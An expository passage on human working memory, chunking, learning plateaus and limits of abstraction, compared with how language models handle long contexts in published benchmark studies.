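Chess masters have usually practised for years before anyone tests them, but *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), by K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon, followed a trainee from the start. The trainee was Faloon, a student whom Ericsson later described in Nautilus as thoroughly typical. He heard random digits at one per second and tried to repeat them. The next list was one digit longer if he got them right and one shorter if he made a mistake. After more than 230 hours of practice, his span had grown from 7 digits to 79.

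Faloon was a keen runner, and he coded groups of three or four digits as running times. For him, 3492 was 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group made no sense as a time, he often coded it as an age. But 79 digits still make at least 20 groups, far more than anyone can hold in working memory, so he combined the groups into larger groups, and those into still larger ones. Ericsson and Chase called this hierarchy a retrieval structure. It resembles the tree of summaries described earlier, except that Faloon could still recover every digit.

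When the experimenters switched from digits to consonants, his span fell back to about six. Months of practice had given him an excellent code for digits but had not enlarged his working memory. The skill did not depend on being a runner. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, a 1987 study, describes training two people with average spans on strings of 80 to 90 digits. They turned the digits into historical dates or concrete nouns and placed these along an imagined route.

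Chase and Ericsson saw the same pattern in people who had never set out to train their memory. Expert telegraphers could lag 15 to 20 words behind the Morse code they were receiving, and mental calculators had digit spans two or three times the normal length.

### Using long-term memory as working memory

Labels and retrieval structures only help if the expert can store new material in long-term memory within seconds. Ericsson and Walter Kintsch argued in *Long-Term Working Memory* (1995) that practice makes this possible within a person's field. The expert keeps a few cues in working memory, and each cue brings back a large body of material stored moments earlier. This explains why an interruption often does experts little harm. Neil Charness found in 1976 that chess players who spent half a minute on an unrelated task after seeing a position recalled nearly as much of it as they would have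 without the interruption. If the position had been in working memory, the other task should have pushed it out.

Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon objected that the theory didn't specify how fast people can store things or where the structures come from. In their rival template theory, a chunk that a player often sees grows into a template, which has a fixed core and open slots. A template for a common opening might fix where the pawns are and leave slots for a bishop and a rook. Learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, but filling a slot takes a fraction of a second, so a master can store a familiar kind of position at a glance but can barely store an unusual one.

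Gobet's review *Expert Memory* tested four theories against evidence on how well chess players recall random positions, positions they see very briefly, and positions when they are interrupted. It found that the original chunking theory fits most of the evidence and that template theory fits it best, though Gobet helped invent template theory, which may have influenced this judgment. *Expert Chess Memory*, which repeated the 1973 experiment, provides better support. It found that masters used much larger chunks than the master in the original experiment. Larger chunks help explain nearly perfect recall of a board, which five or so small chunks could not fully explain.

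According to both theories, experts can greatly extend their working memory, but only for material whose general form they already know.

### Learning the pattern while doing the work

John Sweller, an educational psychologist, began to doubt that people learn the form simply by solving problems. In an experiment from the early 1980s, students had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. For instance, they could get from 31 to 3 by going through 93, 24 and 72. Every problem could be solved by alternating the two moves. Most students solved the problems easily, but very few noticed the rule.

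Sweller's explanation in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) was that people working towards a goal keep comparing where they are with where they want to be, which takes up the working memory they would need to notice a pattern. If so, memory and abstraction aren't independent, contrary to the assumption in the doubling argument. Someone with too little working memory for a problem will also be slow to find the abstraction that would make it smaller.

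Cognitive load theory, which grew out of this, measures difficulty by element interactivity, the number of elements a learner has to consider together. A list of 500 foreign words has low interactivity despite its length, because each word can be learned alone, while an equation with only five symbols has high interactivity, because changing one side affects the other. Knowledge reduces the number of elements. An algebra teacher recognizes the equation as a familiar type and treats it as one element, while a beginner has to consider five symbols and the relations among them.

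Solved problems can spare beginners the search for a solution. Sweller and Graham Cooper had students either study worked examples in algebra or solve the equivalent problems. Those who studied examples needed less time, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. They had no advantage on problems with a different structure, so they had learned particular patterns rather than a general rule. Slava Kalyuga and co-authors (2001) found that trade apprentices learned best from worked examples at first, but with experience did better by solving problems themselves, because reading an explanation of a familiar pattern is extra work.

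Critics, including Ton de Jong in a 2010 review, objected that researchers rarely measure cognitive load separately from its supposed effects. Researchers usually ask people to rate their mental effort on a nine-point scale, but effort can be high because the material is confusing or because the learner is working hard on something useful. For a while the theory counted the second as good load, so researchers could explain almost any result afterwards by calling the load good if people learned and bad if they didn't.

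Defenders replied with better measures and a narrower theory. Some researchers give people a second task while they learn, such as reacting to a signal, and treat slow reactions as a sign of load. Others wrote questionnaires with separate items for hard material and poor explanations. Sweller dropped good load as a separate quantity and defined the other kinds by element interactivity, which a researcher can estimate before the experiment. That helps, but the estimate still depends on what each learner already treats as one element, which is also why chunks are hard to count. The worked-example results are better supported than the explanation for them.

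### Training working memory directly

If working memory limits so much, enlarging it would be useful. In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and co-authors reported that people who practised a demanding memory game for a few weeks improved on tests of reasoning. Players watch a square change position while listening to letters, and have to say when the position or the letter matches the one from several steps back.

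Thomas Redick and co-authors (2013) later compared 20 sessions of this training with equal practice at a visual search task, and with no training. People got much better at the game but no better at reasoning. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme combined 145 comparisons in a 2016 meta-analysis and found that training improved performance on similar memory tests. But when the control group had also done some kind of training, there was no convincing gain in reasoning, reading or arithmetic. Some researchers still defend a small effect on reasoning, mostly citing studies with weaker controls.

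Faloon's consonants had already suggested this outcome. People who practise a memory task seem to learn ways of doing that task, and the capacity underneath stays about the same. Almost everything known to help people hold more in mind works by changing what counts as one item. (Whether that process itself runs into a limit is a question for research on learning plateaus.)

### Notes, interruptions and forgotten goals

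People also write things down, and then remember less. Megan Kelly and Evan Risko (2019) had people study lists of words and save a copy. Those who expected to have the copy during the test recalled fewer words when the experimenters unexpectedly withheld it. Relying on notes this way is sensible as long as the notes stay available and the person remembers to look at them.

Interruptions mainly make people lose their place in a task. Erik Altmann, Gregory Trafton and David Hambrick (2014) gave people a task whose steps they had to repeat in a fixed order. Interruptions of about four seconds tripled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step. They made no more mistakes than usual within the steps, so they had lost only their place and still knew how to do the work.

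Programmers often have to work out where they left off in a long task. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber (2011) analysed 10,000 recorded sessions by 86 programmers and found that editing resumed within a minute in only about one session in ten. The programmers usually looked through several other parts of the code first to rebuild their picture of what they had been doing. Some left themselves a deliberate error that would stop the program from compiling. They would see this reminder the next time they compiled, whereas they would have to remember to open a notes file.

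People can remember a goal and still fail to act on it. In experiments by John Duncan and co-authors (1996), people read letters aloud from one side of a screen, having been told that a plus or minus sign would indicate which side to read next. Some repeatedly ignored the sign, yet could state the rule perfectly when asked. This was most common in people with frontal lobe damage or low scores on reasoning tests, and more likely when the instructions contained several other rules. An agent that changes the invoice format while the owner's condition is still in its context window fails in a similar way, though the cause may be different.

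### What carries over to models

The human working memory limit of about four items doesn't apply to language models. A model can copy out 79 random digits with no practice, and its context window holds many thousands of times as much text as a person can keep in mind. If "working memory" means the text a model can process at once, then models have far more of it than people and still fail at tasks that people finish. This is only weak evidence against raw capacity as the main limit, because a model's effective context can be much smaller than its window and because people rely on much more than working memory in a long task.

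Above all, people rely on a long-term memory that changes while they work. Someone who spends three weeks on the invoicing program forms chunks for it, so that "the Spanish export problem" becomes a single item that brings back the files, the failed fixes and the reason for an odd-looking line. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay fixed during a task. The model has excellent chunks for whatever was common in its training data, such as popular programming languages and standard designs, but new information about this particular program has to stay in its context or be saved to a file as text. Without good notes, a model starts every job in the same position as the outside contractors in METR's comparison, who were far slower than the code's maintainers.

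A notes file can do part of what long-term memory does for experts. Like a chunk, a file name is a short label for a lot of material, and a well-named function lets a model use 200 lines of code without reading them. An expert's cue brings back the right material almost automatically, but an agent has to decide to open the file, use tokens to read it and work out again how it bears on the problem. Models have the advantage that they can reread anything still in their context window, so they can put off deciding what matters until the window is nearly full, whereas people memorizing spoken digits hear each one once and must encode it before the next arrives.

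Sweller's students raise the question of whether an agent busy with its next step has enough capacity left to notice that all its steps follow one rule. A model that treats forty test failures as forty separate problems resembles a student who keeps alternating two moves without noticing the pattern. But the model may have every failure in its context, so it may not be short of working memory as the student was. To test whether it has a comparable limit, researchers have to vary the model's context and the number of things it must relate separately.

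## Learning plateaus and whether people hit limits of abstraction

People get around a small working memory by learning bigger chunks, so any limit on this learning would also limit how complicated their work can become. Psychologists have argued about such limits since the 1890s, when two of them published learning curves for telegraph operators.

### The telegraphers' plateau

William Lowe Bryan, a psychologist at Indiana University, and Noble Harter, a former telegrapher, interviewed telegraph operators and tested two students each week on how many letters of Morse code they could send and receive in a minute. In the results they published in 1897, sending speed rose quickly and then levelled off. Receiving speed rose more slowly, stayed almost flat for many weeks just below the speed required for a main-line job, and then rose again. Operators said that many learners gave up during this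 plateau.

Bryan and Harter offered an explanation in 1899, after testing another student. He came to receive unconnected words faster than random letters, and ordinary sentences faster still, so he must have been listening for something larger than a letter. They proposed that learners build a hierarchy of habits, first for letters, then for words, then for phrases. In their account, a plateau occurs while the lower habits are still becoming automatic, because until then the learner has no attention left for the higher ones. If so, a learner can improve for weeks without getting faster, and a speed test can't distinguish someone who quits on the plateau from someone who has reached a limit.

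The evidence for these plateaus was thin. Fred Keller, who had developed a method for teaching Morse code to American soldiers in the Second World War, argued in "The phantom plateau" (1958) that later studies of code learning had generally failed to find a plateau, although textbooks kept reprinting it. Charles Watson (2002), in a message to a mailing list for hearing researchers, called the original plateaus statistically doubtful. He was more impressed that the students showed no clear sign of reaching a final speed after months of practice.

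Keller and others held that plateaus come from poor teaching. Lesgold, Gabrys and Magone (1990), in *Cognitive and Instructional Theories of Impasses in Learning*, considered this explanation superficial and tried to produce plateaus experimentally. In some of their 19 experiments, people tried to learn to recognise speech sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of the energy at each frequency over time. Many people never worked out what to look for in realistic displays, but people learned from simpler ones without a plateau. The team produced some stalls in learning, but not reliably enough to test any theory of them, and gave up an optional third year of funding.

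### Smooth averages and uneven learners

By then, most psychologists described practice with a smooth curve, the power law. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom showed in 1981 that it fitted tasks as different as making cigars and reading upside-down text:

T = A + B × N^(−α)

where T is the time the task takes after N rounds of practice, A is the part of that time that practice can never remove, B is the part it can, and α sets how fast people improve. If α is 0.3 and A is close to zero, each doubling of practice cuts the time by 19%. The second ten rounds therefore help as much, in proportion, as the second ten thousand.

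Chunking can explain this shape. *Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) models a task in which people respond to any of 1,023 combinations of ten lights. The idea is easier to see with eight lights. A beginner handles eight separate units. Learning the four possible patterns for each of four pairs takes 16 chunks and reduces the eight units to four. Learning the 16 patterns for each group of four lights takes another 32 chunks and leaves two units. Reducing these to one unit takes 255 more chunks, one for every combination with at least one light on. If people learn chunks at a steady rate, each further reduction takes longer, because larger patterns are more numerous and each comes up less often.

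In this theory, as in Bryan and Harter's, people build larger habits from smaller ones, but this one predicts no plateau. A learner can join two familiar pairs into a larger chunk while other pairs are still unfamiliar, so the levels overlap. A hierarchy would therefore make learning stall only if something also stopped people from starting one level before they finished the one below.

Averages can also make learning look smoother than it is. Suppose 100 people each jump from 10 points to 20, one person per day. The group average rises by a tenth of a point a day for 100 days, though nobody improved gradually. Averaging may even have produced the power law itself. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* explains that averaging many exponential learning curves can produce a power-law curve, and *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) reports that most individual learners are better described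 by an exponential curve, usually after an initial delay. An exponential learner closes the same fraction of the remaining gap in every session and soon gets close to a final level, while a power-law learner closes a smaller fraction each time and can keep improving slowly for years. A group's average may therefore seem to rise without end even though each person in the group has nearly stopped improving.

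In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) looked for steps in 25,280 individual curves of 500 scores each. The data came from four games on Lumosity, the commercial brain-training site where Hardy worked. A single power law fitted the averages almost perfectly. But according to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, one curve best described the scores of only 14% to 22% of players, depending on the game. Most of the others needed two or three curves joined end to end. Scores usually dropped at the join, and in over 80% of cases the new curve overtook the old one within 50 games.

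Donner and Hardy's method wrongly found a break in about 18% of simulated learners with a single smooth curve, far too few to account for the result. But the breaks are a fairly small part of learning. After subtracting measurement noise, one smooth curve explained 86% of the variation in scores, and the joined curves explained 91%. Donner and Hardy attributed the breaks to changes of strategy, but they could see only the players' scores, not what the players did.

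### Getting worse before getting better

In "Plateaus, dips, and leaps" (2017), Wayne Gray and John Lindstedt argued for studying such breaks. They reanalysed two classic studies of individual learners and found that in both, performance stalled, dipped while the learner tried a new method, and leapt once the method worked. On this account, more practice of the old method would not have ended the stall.

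Destefano and Gray (*Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*, 2016) could check what learners were doing because they had detailed logs from nine students who each played 248 five-minute games of Space Fortress. In the game, the player steers a ship around a fortress and tries to destroy it while mines appear and chase the ship. The average learning curve was again smooth, although none of the students' individual curves were.

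One student's score was flat from hour 15 to hour 18, fell in hour 19 and jumped in hour 20. In the game, a new mine appears five seconds after the player destroys the fortress or a mine. Much earlier, the student had tried destroying the fortress so quickly that mines never appeared, but scored about 20% less than usual because mines are worth points, and dropped the idea at once. The later method, which required a different way of flying, was to weaken the fortress, hold fire until a mine appeared, and then destroy both within a second. In hour 19 the student's steering and aim got worse, but the student destroyed as many fortresses and mines as before, which suggests the student was experimenting rather than having a bad day.

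That is good evidence that a new method can end a plateau, but the researchers chose the case after seeing the scores, and many dips aren't followed by improvement. New methods also don't always cause leaps. Another student worked out how to save one shot on most mines, which gained about three points each time.

Lesgold and colleagues had also seen performance dip in medicine. In their studies of X-ray diagnosis, doctors in the later years of specialist training did worse than both beginners and senior staff, and a few misread films they had diagnosed correctly years before. The groups were small, but the pattern fits people replacing a simple method with a better one they have not yet mastered.

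People may also stop improving because they stop looking for better methods. Bryan and Harter thought that learners advance once their lower habits are automatic. Ericsson (2006) warned that in everyday activities automatic performance settles at whatever level is good enough, and that experts have to work against this. Both can be true, because a telegrapher who hears letters without effort has attention to spare but may not use it for anything new.

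### A maximum height of abstraction

*Plateaus and Asymptotes*, a short article on the history of this debate, distinguishes a plateau, which a learner can still leave, from an asymptote, the level where performance finally settles. The commenter who made the doubling argument believed that each person has an asymptote for abstraction, and that its height varies continuously from person to person. The commenter inferred this from where people get stuck. Some people get stuck at algebra, and some computer science students get stuck at recursion, in which a function calls itself. Some physics students can handle the quantum mechanics of a fixed number of particles but not quantum field theory, where the number can change.

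Another reader of the thread objected that these people may have run out of time to learn the subject. The reply was that this may not matter much, because the time needed could rise steeply with each level. Someone might learn one level easily in class, need a lot of help with the next, and be unable to learn the one after that in any reasonable time.

Suppose the first level of a subject takes 100 hours to learn and each further level takes three times as long as the one before. Four levels then take 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 hours, or 4,000 in all. A student with 2,000 hours masters three levels and runs out of time about a quarter of the way through the fourth. Doubling the hours or the speed of teaching would get the student through the fourth level, but the fifth would take another 8,100 hours. The student feels unable to go further, although they could learn any level with enough time.

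Learners differ a lot in speed. The Long Island CW Club's *Differences in Student Performance* (2024) cites a 1968 US Army manual in which trainees needed an average of 55 hours to learn to receive Morse code at 12 words per minute. Fast learners needed 18 hours and slow ones up to 110. A course that ended after 50 hours would have failed people who could have met the standard with more practice. If each level takes three times as long to learn as the one before, even this sixfold difference in speed would put two people less than two levels apart after the same amount of practice.

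### Evidence from classrooms

Some apparent ceilings in mathematics seem to come from gaps in earlier knowledge. Robert Siegler and co-authors (2012) found in American and British data that children's knowledge of fractions and division at about age ten predicted their algebra scores in secondary school, after controlling for intelligence, working memory and family background. Unmeasured differences between the children might explain part of this. Element interactivity is also a plausible explanation, because a student who sees ¾ as a single number has fewer elements to handle in an equation than one who still has to work out what it means.

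People seem to have a firm limit on how many things they can relate in one step. Graeme Halford and co-authors (2005) asked people with experience of statistics to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others, so that nobody could split the problem up. Accuracy fell sharply between three variables and four, and with five variables, people did no better than chance. The limit applies to a single step, not to how many levels of abstraction a person can build, because someone who can turn four related variables into one concept can then relate that concept to others. But forming the concept takes time, and a learner who hasn't formed it will have too many things to relate at once at the next level.

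Jan Meyer and Ray Land proposed in 2003 that some ideas are threshold concepts, which change how a student sees a whole subject and are hard to unlearn. Their examples include limits in mathematics and opportunity cost in economics. Students can spend a long time close to grasping such a concept, imitating the right answers without understanding them. Darrell Rowbottom objected in 2007 that the definition is hedged with words like "probably", and that a concept may be a threshold for one student but not for another, so researchers have no clear way to identify one. Even if Meyer and Land are right, students do cross thresholds, so the theory would explain uneven progress better than a permanent halt.

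The strongest claim that people hit a ceiling comes from programming, where many teachers believe that grades form two clusters, one of students who get it and one of students who never will. In 2006, Saeed Dehnadi and Richard Bornat circulated a draft paper claiming that a short test could tell the groups apart before the first lesson. Students had to say what simple lines of code would do, and Dehnadi and Bornat expected those who applied the same rule throughout, even a wrong one, to succeed. Bornat retracted the paper's stronger claims in 2014, though he still thought the test had detected something real.

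Elizabeth Patitsas and co-authors (2016) then checked whether the two groups exist. They analysed 778 sets of final grades from computer science courses at a large university, and only 5.8% passed a statistical test for more than one peak, close to the 5% that a conventional test flags by chance. They also showed ambiguous graphs to 53 computer science professors. The professors were more likely to see two peaks if the researchers had reminded them of the common belief that grades have two peaks, or if they thought some students have an innate gift for the subject.

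This is strong evidence against two separate kinds of student, at least at that university, but weak evidence against the forum claim. Ceilings that vary continuously would produce a single peak, and students who drop out early may not appear in final grades. Two peaks would not have proved a ceiling either, because Anthony Robins showed by simulation in 2010 that equally able students can split into two groups if mastering each concept makes the next one easier and missing it makes the next one harder.

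Giving people who are stuck more time or better teaching is a better way to tell whether they have hit a fixed ceiling or whether further progress just takes more effort. After his work on Morse code, Keller helped to invent courses in which students go at their own pace and must pass each unit before starting the next. Chen-Lin Kulik and co-authors (1990) combined 108 controlled evaluations of courses that required such mastery, and found that exam scores rose by about half a standard deviation, with larger gains for weaker students. Many weak students in ordinary courses had therefore not reached their limit. But mastery courses could also take more of students' time, and in colleges the self-paced ones often had lower completion rates. A steep rise in the effort needed to progress would explain both the higher scores and the lower completion rates, while a fixed ceiling could explain only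 why some students never finish.

A decisive study would follow people who had given up on a subject, teach them well for several times the usual hours, and record how long each level took. If people have fixed ceilings, each person would stop progressing at some level however long the teaching continued. If each level just takes longer than the last, they would slowly get through another one. Short experiments can't distinguish these explanations. The people who learned nothing from Lesgold's displays had only a few hours, so they may have reached a ceiling or just needed more time.

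A fixed limit on the abstraction people can learn is also hard to identify because subjects change. Calculus was at the frontier of research in the 1670s, and teenagers now learn it. Better notation may have made calculus less abstract without changing people's limit, but testing that would require measuring how abstract a subject is separately from how hard it is to learn. For now, the evidence better supports the view that each further level of abstraction takes more effort to learn. The limit on how many things people can relate at once may be one reason.

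### Plateaus across AI models

AI models would have reached a plateau if several in a row failed the same long tasks, even though each had more training or a larger context window than the last. The test would also have to be able to measure higher scores, so a flat line at METR's 16-hour limit would not count. To attribute the plateau to abstraction, researchers would have to find that the models kept failing tasks that require a new concept while improving on equally long tasks that don't, and that they succeeded once they were given the concept.

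Averaging can hide sudden jumps here as well. A time horizon combines results from many tasks, and the GPT-5 agent consistently passed or consistently failed most tasks near its horizon. If each new model reliably passes a few more tasks than the last, the horizon can rise smoothly even though the success rate on any single task jumps. A smooth trend in the horizon is therefore weak evidence that the underlying abilities grow smoothly.

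Human learning curves are a poor guide to progress across a series of AI models, because a learning curve follows one brain as it practises one task, while each new model may be a different learner. Developers change their methods and the model's size and training data, so a limit that stopped one model need not stop the next. They can also look for a new method while the current model stays in use, so users may never see a dip in performance.

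Effort also grows differently for people and AI models. For a person who practises ten hours a week, each doubling of total practice takes twice as long as the last, so improvement slows down even if every doubling helps equally. If developers doubled the amount of training every year and the same power law held, the 19% gain would arrive every year. Similarly, if each level of abstraction takes three times as much effort as the last, a student with a fixed number of hours a week soon gets stuck, while a series of models whose training resources tripled every year could gain about one level a year for as long as that growth continued.

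## Experiments that vary how much context a model has

Researchers can test whether models run short of working memory (here, the text a model can use at once) by varying the length of the input while keeping the task the same. Models usually do worse as the input grows, but this could happen for any of three reasons. Suppose the agent repairing the invoicing program changes the invoice format at step 310, against the owner's instructions. The owner's message may have dropped out of the window because the window was too small. The message may still have been there, but the agent used its window badly. Or the window may also have held 100,000 tokens of test output, without which the agent would have kept the format. A bigger window would solve the first problem, do little for the second and perhaps worsen the third.

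To find out whether extra context does harm, an experimenter has to give the model the same relevant information with less text around it. Many studies don't isolate the effect of the extra text. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that researchers also confuse context length with the number of steps in a task and with how long a system's memory lasts.

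### Why a long input might do harm

When a transformer produces a token, each attention head scores every earlier token for relevance. The head turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e^score, and uses them to take a weighted average of information from the tokens. If the one relevant token scores 10 and all the others score 0, the relevant token gets 96% of the weight when there are 1,000 other tokens, 18% when there are 100,000, and 2% when there are a million.

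Distractors, which resemble the relevant text, can do more damage than a much larger amount of unrelated text. Adding 50 distractors with a score of 9 to the 1,000 tokens would cut the relevant token's share of attention from 96% to 5%. Real models have many heads and can learn to give relevant tokens far higher scores, so the drop need not be this large.

Distance might also matter, because attention scores depend partly on how far apart two tokens are. Models learn to handle distance from their training texts, few of which contain a question whose answer depends on something 100,000 tokens earlier. A model might therefore do badly over long distances even if all the text in between were blank.

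### Adding length without adding information

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, came closest to isolating the effect of context length. They split each problem into evidence, such as the facts in a maths problem, and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays after the evidence and before the question. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word, to check that it could still find them.

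Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, could usually find the evidence but often couldn't use it. When essays padded the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24 points lower than without the essays. In the simplest task, the models saw the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. With about 7,000 tokens of input, Llama's score on this task fell from 96% to 37%, while its recitation score fell by only 8 points.

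The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Llama still lost 48 points on the sums, and Mistral lost 30 on school maths. The researchers then masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version. The evidence and question were still up to 30,000 positions apart. At that distance, Llama lost 50 points on the sums and 20 on school maths, and Mistral lost 34 and 15.

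Masking the filler rules out distraction and thinned attention as causes, which leaves the distance between the evidence and the question. In another version, the spaces came before the evidence, so the evidence was right next to the question. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Distance can't explain those losses, but attention to the spaces might. Du and colleagues conclude that length does harm by itself, though their experiments show more precisely that distance and extra tokens can each do harm. Llama and Mistral encode only how far apart two tokens are, so if the filler were both masked and placed before the evidence, the models would do almost the same computation as on the short prompt and should lose almost no accuracy.

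Larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums and 7 points on school maths, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school maths. The figures for Claude are identical for two different tasks, so they probably contain a mistake. The masking test covered only the two small models. The study is good evidence that distance can do harm, but all five models are now old, so its figures are a poor estimate of how much distance harms current agents.

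Du and colleagues also tried a simple fix. The model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem from a fresh prompt that contains the recitation but not the long text. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score on school maths from 36% to 67%, close to the 71% it got with no essays. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about long collections of documents. The short prompt contains no information that the long one lacked, so the models had been using their context windows badly, partly because of the surplus text. But the method requires the model to recognise all the evidence it will need, which is much harder for an agent in the middle of a repair.

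### Finding the right sentence

In the standard "needle in a haystack" test, a model has to find one sentence in a long document. The question often repeats words from the sentence, so the model can succeed by matching words. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark by Ali Modarressi and co-authors, removes most of this overlap. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the document mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden.

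Small models still do badly with long contexts. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's score falls from 37% with 4,000 tokens of text to 17% with 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's from 31% to 4%. Four methods that adjust how a model encodes position raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 32,000 tokens to between 22% and 29%, so position probably accounts for some of the failures. But the best method also raised the score at 4,000 tokens from 37% to 57%, so it did more than offset the effect of length.

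Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) points out that 72% of NoLiMa's questions require outside knowledge, such as which city a museum is in. A model may therefore fail because it lacks that knowledge, but this can't explain why the same model does worse when the document gets longer.

Chroma tested whether 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, could find the sentence that answered a question, and varied how closely that sentence matched the question. With short inputs, the better models found even poor matches, but as the input grew, their scores fell faster on poor matches than on close ones. Chroma then added distractors, such as a professor's writing advice when the question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the effect grew with the length of the input. Claude models often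 replied that they could find no answer, whereas GPT models were more likely to give a wrong answer confidently.

All 18 models found the target sentence more easily when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, and Chroma could not explain why. The students in Chekaf and colleagues' memory experiment did better with orderly material, but unlike the models, they had to remember the material instead of ignoring it.

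The comparison most relevant to agents used 306 questions about a user's past conversations with a chatbot. Models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering raised their scores on both versions, but a gap remained. Some of the gap, especially for Claude, came from models declining to answer when the evidence seemed ambiguous. Chroma, which ran the comparison, makes a database that finds relevant text for AI applications, so it benefits if long contexts work badly. It published its code so others can check the results.

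Newer tests measure separately whether models can find evidence and whether they can use it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters, roughly 250,000 tokens, and requires models to cite the sentences that support their answers. Its conclusion that models fail mainly at finding evidence seems to contradict Du and colleagues, whose models failed even after finding all of it. But they deliberately made the evidence easy to find by putting it all in one block at the start. The models in both studies may have been weak at both tasks, with the harder task in each test causing most of the failures.

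### Old values and new ones

Agents' records are full of near-duplicates. In the invoicing repair, the agent might run the same test 30 times and get a different number of failures each time, and only the latest number matters. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested whether models can ignore outdated values. It gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools". Each category received between 3 and 400 successive values, mixed in with updates to the other categories. The model then had to give the latest value of every category.

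Scores fell by about the same number of points each time the number of updates doubled. The largest models still did fairly well after 400 updates, but nearly all the mid-sized ones fell from a perfect score to zero. At first, most wrong answers were earlier values of the same category. With more updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

More updates also mean a longer input, so Wang and Sun also ran a version with a fixed input length. The model always saw updates to all 46 categories, but it had to track and report anywhere from one to all of them. Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly every time with two categories and less than 5% of the time with 46. The whole input fit in the context window, so the limit must be on how many values the model can keep separate. Asking for a few values at a time should avoid much of the problem.

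Across 30 open models, larger models resisted interference better, but models with longer context windows did not. This fits the forum commenter's suggestion that a model's working memory depends on the width of its residual stream as well as the length of its context. The support is weak because larger models also have more layers and often more training, and because size and window length together explained only 26% of the differences in resistance between models.

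Telling models to forget the old values hardly helped. Wrong answers began to cluster just before the point where the instruction appeared, as if it had drawn attention to the values the model was supposed to ignore. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which a user asked for the current values and an assistant answered, followed by a new request with the remaining updates. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. Reasoning before answering didn't help in three of the four pairs of models compared.

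All these models date from May 2025 or earlier. An agent can avoid the problem even if its model is bad at this, because ordinary software can keep one current value for each test and overwrite it after every run. The agent then reads one number instead of 30. This doesn't work if the agent also needs the history, for instance to see that failures rise whenever it edits a particular file.

Wang and Sun consider the task a measure of working memory, because people with more working memory resist interference better. In experiments they cite, people's recall of the latest value stops getting worse after a certain number of updates, whereas the models' scores kept falling. But people in memory experiments usually can't look back at the list, and the models had all of it in their context. A fairer comparison would be with someone searching a printed list for the last entry in each category.

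The n-back task, the game used in the memory training described earlier, has the same problem. Dongyu Gong and co-authors gave it to ChatGPT in a 2024 study. To compare each item with the one n steps back, people have to hold the last few items in mind and keep replacing them. A model can attend to every earlier item, so it doesn't need to hold any in mind. If it fails, it has probably compared the wrong items or lost track of the rule. Both tasks therefore test how well a model selects from its context rather than how much it can store.

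### Questions about an agent's history

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on records that look more like an agent's, from 32,000 to 4 million tokens long. In the records, an agent tries to identify a hidden Pokémon, a character from a video game series. It searches a database, makes a guess and learns which attributes of the guess are right and whether each number in the guess is too high or too low. The model then answers questions about the record, such as how often certain feedback occurred or which Pokémon fits all the clues. A script generated the records, so the benchmark tests whether a model understands an agent's history but not whether it can act over a long period.

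Scores fell for nearly every model as the record got longer. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash started well but declined past 256,000 tokens, and at a million they scored below 30% and 40% respectively. The open models scored close to zero at that length. Grok 4.1 stayed above 50% even at 2 million tokens, so a model can still use a record that long. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier.

The total length of a record was a poor guide to its difficulty. Fang and colleagues also calculated how many tokens a model has to go through to find and assemble the evidence for one answer. GPT-4.1's results for records of 128,000 tokens were:

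| Database output | Question is about | Tokens to go through | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long lists | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68% |
| Short lists | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47% |
| Short lists | Database output | 3,041 | 36% |
| Long lists | Database output | 11,440 | 25% |

The records with short lists needed hundreds of rounds to reach 128,000 tokens, while those with long lists needed far fewer. GPT-4.1 did better when it had to skip a few huge blocks of irrelevant output than when it had to follow the feedback through hundreds of small steps. This is encouraging for agents whose windows fill up with test logs, provided the logs don't contain the answer. However, the four rows also involve different questions, so the number of tokens to go through may not have caused the differences.

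Another version replaced the Pokémon and their attributes with meaningless codes. On the hardest task, which requires combining all the clues, GPT-4.1 scored 30% to 40% on shorter records with real names, but nearly every model scored close to zero with codes. When the names were real, the models may have relied on what they already knew about Pokémon instead of working through the clues. The result also resembles how chess masters did on shuffled boards, where familiar patterns no longer helped them.

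Qwen3-30B, one of the open models, generally did worse with an external memory system than with the plain record. Every clue matters in these puzzles, so a system that keeps only part of the record is likely to lose something essential. Theory predicts that compression will fail on this kind of task, and such systems may work much better on others.

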